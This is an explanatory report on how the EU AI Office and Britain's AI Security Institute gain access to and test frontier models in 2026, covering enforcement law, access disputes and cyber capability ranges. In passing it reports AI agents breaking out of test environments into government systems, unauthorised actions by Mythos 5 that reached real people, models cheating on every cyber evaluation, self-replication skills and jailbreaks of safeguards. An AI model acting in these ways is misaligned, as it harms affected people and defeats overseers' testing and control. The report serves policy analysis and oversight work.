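The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The developer can see the documents the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Unredacted documents generally go only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not show them to their client.

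A developer that is fined can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but each step in the investigation, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts that period. The limit is ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. Because models go out of date within months, a fine could easily concern a model that nobody has used for years.

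Developers have fewer explicit rights at the earlier stages. The AI Act's recital on enforcement, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives them the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance regulation, except where the Act has a more specific rule. These include the right to know the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, to comment before it takes effect.

### Models outside the Commission's reach

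The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the Act to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Even a French company's model would fall outside the Act if the company offered it only in America. A developer can therefore avoid the Commission by keeping a model off the EU market, or release it elsewhere first and deal with the Commission's questions when it enters the EU.

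The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a second exclusion for research, in the article on scope. After a release, the Commission can ask how the developer tested the model during development, but it has no clear right to examine the model during that testing, when AISI does much of its work.

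Internal use is harder to classify. Developers can use a powerful model inside the company for months before anyone outside gets access. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, deals with a provider that builds its model into a system of its own and puts that system to use. The Act then treats the model as being on the market unless it meets three conditions:

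- the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others
- it doesn't affect people's rights
- it has no systemic risk

A frontier model would usually not meet the third condition, so its developer couldn't rely on this exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise counts internal use that is essential to a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

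Suppose Larch's engineers spend six months using an unreleased model to write code for Larch's existing products. The Commission could argue that the model is already essential to those products. Larch could answer that the research exclusion applies because it is still developing the model. If all the engineers work in California, Larch could add that it has put nothing into service in the EU. The text allows either position, and the dispute would concern some of the most capable models.

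### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems and gave the AI Office powers over AI systems in addition to its powers over models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the new powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the power to fine model providers.

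The AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company, or another company in the same group, builds on its own general-purpose model. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, it also has sole responsibility for systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority supervises one that an unrelated retailer builds on the same model. National authorities remain responsible for several kinds of system regardless of who built the model, including those used in critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts.

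For systems, the AI Office can do several things that it can't do under the articles on models:

- enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms
- order a company to keep data and documents
- charge a company that broke the rules for the cost of the investigation
- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover

Larch's €4 billion turnover averages about €11 million a day, so the daily penalty could reach roughly €550,000. At that rate, it would take about seven months to reach the €120 million maximum fine under Article 101, but it would be added to other fines and continue until Larch complied.

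If Larch gave the AI Office misleading information about its chatbot, the maximum fine would be 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, compared with 3% or €15 million if the information concerned the underlying model. Christoph wrongly applied the 1% tier to models in May. The AI Office can now use that tier, but for systems.

The Omnibus left Articles 53, 55, 91 to 93 and 101 unchanged, so developers' duties for their models and the fines stayed the same. But the AI Office gained some indirect influence over models, because most frontier developers sell their own chatbots and coding tools. If Larch refused to withdraw a dangerous model, the office could act against the Larch chatbot that runs on it and impose penalties for each day of delay, provided the chatbot itself broke the Act. The office may also use what it finds in an inspection for any purpose under the Act, which appears to include supervising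 the model. However, inspectors can only enter premises in the EU, and the largest developers do most of their technical work in the United States.

The new text entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the usual budget procedure. Its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the text sets no number.

### Britain's promised law

No British statute gives AISI powers over developers, so a developer that refuses it access faces no penalty. If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release, it can tell the developer and ministers, but the UK has no law on frontier models that would let AISI or ministers stop the release.

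Labour had planned to change this. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but its programme didn't include an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and make the institute independent of his department. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill. On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported on the lapsed plan for compulsory pre-release testing.

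A week earlier, the government had rejected a proposal for an emergency power to switch off access to a dangerous model. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same model was available abroad or someone developed a similar one there, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

The government announced narrower plans in October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They wanted the rules to cover AI risks, including autonomous systems that escape human oversight. They would also consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how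 the state should respond to an incident that AI agents cause. The government also promised to support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system.

These were plans to explore options, and ministers left the details to talks with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". The mention of operators suggests that the new duties would fall mainly on the organisations that run essential services. A hospital might have to report that an AI agent had disrupted its network. That report would be useful, but it wouldn't give AISI access to a developer's unreleased model.

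The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sounded more ambitious. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech given the same day, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on law alone. In the Cabinet Office announcement, he told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He could not compel them to comply, whereas the Commission can give a developer much the same instruction and fine it for refusing.

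Ministers may disagree about how to regulate frontier AI. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Two months later, on 30 November, Burnham proposed independent checks on developers. The following Sunday his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a law requiring independent testing (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026). The two positions are compatible if the checks are voluntary or if many countries require them together, but in either case Burnham's proposal adds less to what AISI already does.

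### Should AISI have statutory powers?

Reynolds's main worry was that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, and he argued that no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so Britain would be trying to regulate companies that mostly work elsewhere. The EU has the same problem, but it has about 450 million people to Britain's 69 million, so a developer would give up far more by leaving.

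Reynolds's argument is much stronger against a power to delay or block releases than against a right to test. A developer that already gives AISI early access voluntarily would lose little if the law required it to continue, and would have little reason to abandon the British market over that requirement. A power to delay or block its releases would harm it much more.

*Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. It treats the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of power to stop a system as separate gaps. It also lists controls on internal deployment, where EU law is unclear too. The committee answered the economic objection by arguing that AI won't spread through the British economy if people don't trust it, and that recent incidents,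 in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, have damaged that trust.

Another argument for legal powers is that voluntary access can disappear for reasons unrelated to AISI. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A British law requiring access would have given the companies a reason to refuse the request, but it might also have encouraged them to delay releasing their models in Britain, so it's unclear whether AISI would have seen the models any sooner.

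Voluntary testing also has a selection problem. A developer with a careful safety team and good results has more reason to invite AISI in than one that suspects its model is dangerous or has skimped on safeguards. AISI may therefore learn the least about the models that most need testing, and only a legal power could compel a developer that keeps refusing.

One objection is that compulsory powers would spoil the cooperation AISI now has. A developer's engineers can currently tell AISI's testers about a weakness they haven't fixed, or suggest where to look for one, without creating evidence for a penalty. If AISI could punish developers, their lawyers would want to approve every message. AISI might get the access the law specified but lose the informal help that makes a short test productive. It might also find it harder to hire researchers who want to do science rather than build legal cases.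 The institute's founders seem to have had similar concerns when they insisted that it was not a regulator.

The fear is reasonable but easy to overstate. The AI Office can fine developers but still prefers to begin with informal dialogue, and developers have reason to cooperate when the alternative is a formal request. Only the participants could say whether developers are as candid in those conversations as they are with AISI.

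Parliament could also let AISI go on testing by agreement and give a different authority the power to demand access when a developer refused. Developers would know that AISI couldn't fine them, but that refusing to work with it might bring in an authority that could. How well this worked would depend on how much AISI had to tell that authority. If it had to pass on every finding, developers would soon treat the two as one body.

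In his speech, Narayan recalled that Britain's early laws protecting children in the mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833 with four inspectors. He concluded that passing laws is not enough and that a government also needs expert institutions such as AISI. The comparison fits the AI Office fairly well, since it has the law but is short of inspectors. It fits AISI less well, because the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter any mill without the owner's consent, and AISI has no comparable right.

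## How each body gets access to new models

AISI gets to test new models because developers agree. The AI Office can demand access, but only to models the AI Act covers. The access that EU bodies publicly confirmed in 2026 came through negotiation. AISI probably saw most of the year's major models before release. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited five months for a model from Anthropic's Mythos series and then received one that Anthropic had already replaced.

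### What developers give AISI

The promises developers made at Bletchley in 2023 do not set a minimum testing period or list what developers must hand over. Each developer therefore decides, for each model, what AISI sees and when.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has given AISI a good deal of access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises the company's September 2025 account of this work. According to that account, government researchers received internal security information and models at several stages of development, in configurations that the public never saw. They also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones, and looked for ways around both the safeguards and the classifiers.

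The configuration matters because developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and then put classifiers around it. A tester who has only the public version can't easily tell whether the model is unable to break into a network or is able to but refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, also describes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Outside evaluators may get a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

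Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone. Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, is available only to users the company has vetted.

AISI has tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI ran Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that protect the company's generally available models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models, also without cyber safeguards. These results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the model, but they are the relevant ones if someone gets past the safeguards or steals the model.

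The time AISI has to test a model before launch depends on when the developer has a version ready and when it wants to sell it. Work by one of Anthropic's private testers gives some idea of how much testing can involve: Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. AISI's tests can also produce a lot of material to read, such as the 122 runs in the cyber testing that included Mythos 5. If a tester needed half a day to review each run, the review would take 61 days of work, or about two weeks for a team of six.

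That may be one reason some of AISI's results appear long after a model's release. It published its report on Mythos 5's behaviour eight weeks after the model came out, and the results of its hardest hacking test of GPT-6 Astra almost three months after that model's release. Such results can still lead to fixes, but they come too late to affect the launch.

In return, the developer gets expert testing. According to Ticong, AISI's findings informed changes to Anthropic's defences. Anthropic also received AISI's transcripts of the Mythos 5 runs and used them for its own investigation, which it published in October alongside a separate AISI report. Developers can also cite AISI's work publicly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, includes AISI's results from a cyber range, a simulated network for measuring hacking ability.

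The developer also risks being embarrassed by what AISI publishes. AISI's August 2026 report on Mythos 5 described unauthorised actions that had reached real people and organisations.

### ENISA's access is not AI Office access

Article 92 lets the AI Office demand access to a model under certain conditions. But this power clearly applies only once the model is on the EU market, so the office can't count on seeing a model in the weeks before launch.

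ENISA is a separate agency and can't use that power. It tests models because developers let it, much as AISI does.

Press reports are often unclear about the legal basis for access. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presented ENISA's tests as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act's system at work. It credited Article 55 with giving regulators the ability to examine models, but that ability comes from Article 92. It correctly described ENISA's access to Mythos as a voluntary arrangement.

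If ENISA found something alarming, it could tell Anthropic and the Commission, but it couldn't order a change or impose a fine under the AI Act. The AI Office would have to use its own powers, perhaps starting with a request for documents. Since the access is voluntary, Anthropic could presumably withdraw it without breaking the Act.

### April to June: Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to make it generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that these were 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations, which Anthropic didn't name.

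AISI published its assessment of Mythos six days after the announcement. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute had tested the model and already acted on what it found.

European agencies knew much less. According to The Decoder's summary of Politico's reporting, Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic because the company had signed the EU's code of practice, but there was no answer on whether the office had access to Mythos.

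Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't put the model on the market. This explains why the Commission couldn't demand access, though it had no enforcement powers before August anyway. But AISI had no legal claim to the model either, so Caroli's explanation doesn't account for why Anthropic didn't offer the Commission access.

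The Decoder's explanation was that the EU had no body able to work with Anthropic at AISI's technical level. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, made a similar point in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). He thought Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, with minimal bureaucracy and risk of leaks. AISI had a record of such work, whereas the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Schaefer also reported that the US government opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, so Anthropic may not have been free to choose who got access.

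The dispute became public in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. According to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the committee that her office had held talks with Anthropic but still had no access. But she also described her office's "analysis of the model", which must have relied on what others had found or published.

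At the hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, disagreed that the matter was urgent. He expected some painful years but no "doomsday", and pointed out that companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and patch their own vulnerabilities.

George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's dealings with governments, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model for cybersecurity. Schaefer, writing on 12 May, treated the model as already shared with EU authorities, while LaCasse described continuing talks. Either way, OpenAI made the offer to the Commission and its AI Office independently of Article 92. By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without result.

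Commission officials then planned a 28 May trip to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask for access, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). In June Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on "secure access". Security is a reasonable concern because anyone who broke into ENISA's test setup might get hold of one of the world's best hacking tools.

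### September: ENISA gets in and AISI is left out

Anthropic had a newer model before ENISA could start. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. American export restrictions cut off foreign users that month. After a government review, Mythos 5 still went only to selected American organisations, although AISI could still test it.

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and on 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The following week, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic hadn't let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release but had given access to comparable American organisations. On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

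ENISA waited about a week for OpenAI's model and three months for Anthropic's. It still didn't have Mythos 5.1, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If the cyber safeguards were on, ENISA will learn little from its results about what the model can do without them.

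Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, which the Financial Times called the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report in April that AISI had tested at least 16 models but only three frontier models before their public launch. The Decoder's count may have been out of date, or the Financial Times may have defined "major model" narrowly. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* made the more modest claim that AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

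Anthropic didn't explain its decision publicly. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Pressure from Washington.** British officials suspected that Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration. The administration's reported request that developers withhold new models from AISI, since reversed, fits that suspicion. But OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.
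- **Caution after the Mythos 5 incident.** Ticong reported that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. This wouldn't explain why American testers got the model.
- **Resentment.** AISI had published its critical report four weeks before the launch. It also caught OpenAI's agents misbehaving, and OpenAI kept cooperating, but 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions involved Mythos 5, so Anthropic had more to resent.

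Pressure from Washington looks the most likely, because there is a report of an actual request. The other two rest only on timing.

### November: AISI is back

Anthropic released its next flagship ten weeks later, on 9 November, in two versions, and let organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). AISI had tested the new model. Two days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) published *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card. The review's sections on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, include one on AISI's testing. To have results ready by then, AISI almost certainly had some version of the model before 9 November.

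OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. AISI released its cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks later, on 1 December, but did not state in the summary when it got access to the model. AISI could have had the model before the launch or tested it quickly afterwards.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI access | AISI access before release? | EU access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
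| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, partners only | Yes | Probably | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes | Probably | ENISA, confirmed 10 September |
| Claude Opus 5 | Between 9 June and 1 September | Yes | Probably | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not before release | No | None as of mid-September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Yes | ENISA, confirmed 10 September |
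| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | Almost certainly | None reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Yes | Unclear | None reported |

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are marked "probably" because Mythos 5.1 was reported to be the first model Anthropic had withheld. ITPro gave an example of earlier access but mixed up the two models, so the evidence for Mythos 5 is thinner. Opus 5 is marked "probably" because AISI's results are in its system card, which a developer normally publishes at launch. *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) reported that OpenAI held the model back over safety concerns, so the table has no row for it.

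The table also leaves out ordinary public access. Officials in Brussels can open an account and use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. But Fable's safeguards block much of what a cybersecurity tester would want to measure.

### Does voluntary access have "no teeth"?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 news by arguing that an institute "has no teeth" if it depends on developers to volunteer their models. He wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

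This correctly describes AISI's legal position, and did so even when AISI was getting every model it wanted. Anthropic said no, launched anyway and faced no penalty. The British government didn't criticise the company, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies.

There is weaker evidence for the other suggestion in Newton-Rex's phrase, that developers will shut AISI out whenever it suits them. When the story broke, TNW proposed a sensible test. If Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release, the refusal would look like an exception. If it didn't, and OpenAI followed Anthropic's example, AISI would lose the access that its work depends on. Anthropic's next model did reach AISI, almost certainly before release. OpenAI has also kept giving AISI its models, though it's unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra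 arrived before release.

This is only partly reassuring. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of Washington and resumed access when Washington relented, AISI's access in November depended on a decision in which it had little say. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the refusal "just the start of what is to come" and dismissed any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years. The access in November is evidence against his prediction, but the two-year period does not end until 2028.

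Anthropic also showed that it could launch a model without AISI and still have outside testers. METR, a research group, examined Mythos 5.1's autonomous abilities, and Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. These groups don't fully replace a government institute. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the refusal a "worrying precedent" partly because AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But AISI can only offer developers better testing, and a developer that thinks its existing testing is good enough can decline.

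Newton-Rex proposes mandatory testing, which would have helped in September only if Parliament had drafted the law well. Mythos 5.1 went to selected American organisations, so a law limited to products on sale in Britain would not have covered it directly. Such a law could still have covered the underlying model through Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released for general use. Mythos Preview had no public version, so the law might not have covered it at all, but AISI was able to test it because Anthropic agreed.

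### Did legal pressure win the EU its access?

The Commission applied pressure. In May its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, promised that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Sioli reminded the European Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August. Anthropic made its offer to ENISA within weeks, and ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, 39 days after the powers took effect. If Anthropic expected the regulator to compel it to give access in August, it had good reason to agree in June and get some credit for cooperating.

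The Commission hasn't said whether the pressure led Anthropic to admit ENISA, and other causes are plausible. OpenAI's offer in May made Anthropic look uncooperative next to its main rival, and would have done so without the AI Act. The members of the European Parliament who wanted access for ENISA were also applying political pressure, which doesn't depend on Article 92. The talks on secure access and the American restrictions explain the three-month wait after June better than EU law does.

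Anthropic gave the model to ENISA and not to the AI Office, which has the legal powers. The Commission may have been happy with this arrangement, because ENISA was the agency that the members of parliament had named and it knows more about hacking. Anthropic could therefore still have been acting out of fear of Article 92, even though it did not give the model to the body that could use it.

The legal explanation fits Mythos 5.1 less well. By September the Commission had its powers, and Anthropic was offering the same underlying model to the general public as Fable 5.1, through an Irish company that acts as its provider in Europe. The Commission's legal position was therefore much stronger than it had been with Mythos Preview, yet ENISA got the older model. The prospect of enforcement probably helped produce the June offer, but if legal pressure had been decisive in September, the EU would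 likely have received the newly released model.

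## What the AI Security Institute tests and what developers change as a result

AISI runs two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past the protections a developer has put around a model. AISI's best-known results come from capability tests, but the clearest changes that developers credit to AISI came from safeguard tests.

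### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 is a good example of a capability evaluation. It measured hacking ability, one of several risks AISI studies, along with loss of control and AI's influence on people's views. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, at first by questioning models in a chat window and later with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

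Each of those challenges tests one skill, but a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the builders planted a vulnerable route for it to find.

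To run such a test, evaluators connect the model to software that lets it type commands. The model enters a command, reads the output and decides what to try next, often for hours. AISI's testing platform is called Inspect, and the institute published its code in April 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that gives the model its instructions and tools, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Other researchers can therefore run the same evaluation on a different model without rebuilding the test. AISI has since published dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for isolating AI agents from other systems, and Inspect Scout, which helps testers analyse the transcripts of long runs.

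Mythos Preview had ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and took over the whole network three times, which no model had done before. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts prove that it can do the task, but such a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. The standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

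Full solves also depend very heavily on reliability. If every step had the same independent chance s of success, then

chance of completing all 32 steps = s³²

With s = 96.3% the model would finish 30% of the time, and with s = 98.4% it would finish 60% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real steps aren't equally hard and a model can often retry one. But it helps explain how a slightly better model can go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

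A model's score can be too high or too low. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to read transcripts to check that a model did what the task required. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was still improving when it ran out of tokens, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

AISI then reports the results. Its post on Mythos Preview doesn't include what its testers told Anthropic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes frequent technical meetings between the two during earlier work, with daily contact at critical times.

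On 15 April, two days after AISI published its findings, the technology secretary and a Cabinet Office minister wrote an open letter to business leaders. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) warned that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. The government's press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), cited AISI's analysis of Mythos.

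AISI published the test's limits along with the score. The Last Ones had no active defenders and lacked security tools that many companies use, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

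A cyber range shows what a model can do at one point in time. To estimate the rate of progress, AISI uses a larger set of narrower tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a single program. It published the results in May 2026 in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI first worked out how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Then it ran the models, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and calculated each model's time horizon: the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fitted an exponential curve to the best models at each date:

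H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that d was 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024.

A time horizon of 16 minutes grows to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months.

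The estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results on software tasks from METR, the research group that also tests Anthropic's models, imply a similar figure of 4.2 months.

The test suite has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Both models were clearly ahead of the trend, but AISI couldn't tell by how much because it had no harder tasks of this kind. The token limit also lowers the scores. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

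### The hardest range

AISI had the same problem with its ranges. It received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the first version. With so few attempts, that rise could easily be luck, but the newer version also solved AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment and which no model, including the first version, had solved before.

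AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The new range has stronger security and no planted route, so a model has to find a way through that the builders didn't intend. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both of the newest OpenAI models it had tested solved the range in every completed run.

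| Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
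| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. By the same method as before, twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate above roughly 74%, so this result is much more certain than April's.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper to run than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Its median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429. Headlines cited its best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some press reports compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it. A fair comparison would need human attackers on the same range.

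The conditions matter a great deal here:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- The models had no internet access.

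The setup error is the most awkward of these because it in effect gave the models a foothold from the start, so the test doesn't show that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. A smaller network could make an attack harder, because it has fewer weak points, or easier, because there is less to search. AISI regards the result as a minimum, since the models might do more in another setting or with a larger budget.

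AISI had expected the range to last much longer, and has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year. In May, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, said her biggest worry was how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond to it. AISI is one of the quicker parts of government, but models are now outgrowing its tests faster than it can build them.

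### Beyond hacking

AISI compiled two years of its test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, with biology and chemistry among the main subjects. On AISI's written questions, human experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Frontier models had far surpassed them in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. Someone who knows the answers may still be unable to carry out an experiment, so AISI also tests whether models can write laboratory procedures and work out why one has failed.

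Self-replication tests measure the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. The AI Security Institute found that success rates on these tests rose from 5% to 60%. This increase is worrying, but completing separate tasks in a test environment is easier than spreading unnoticed across real systems.

The safeguard results were more encouraging. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods that get past a model's safety rules for many different requests. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a large improvement but noted that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Several hours of expert work is a real obstacle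 for an amateur but a small one for a determined group, particularly if the group can then share the method.

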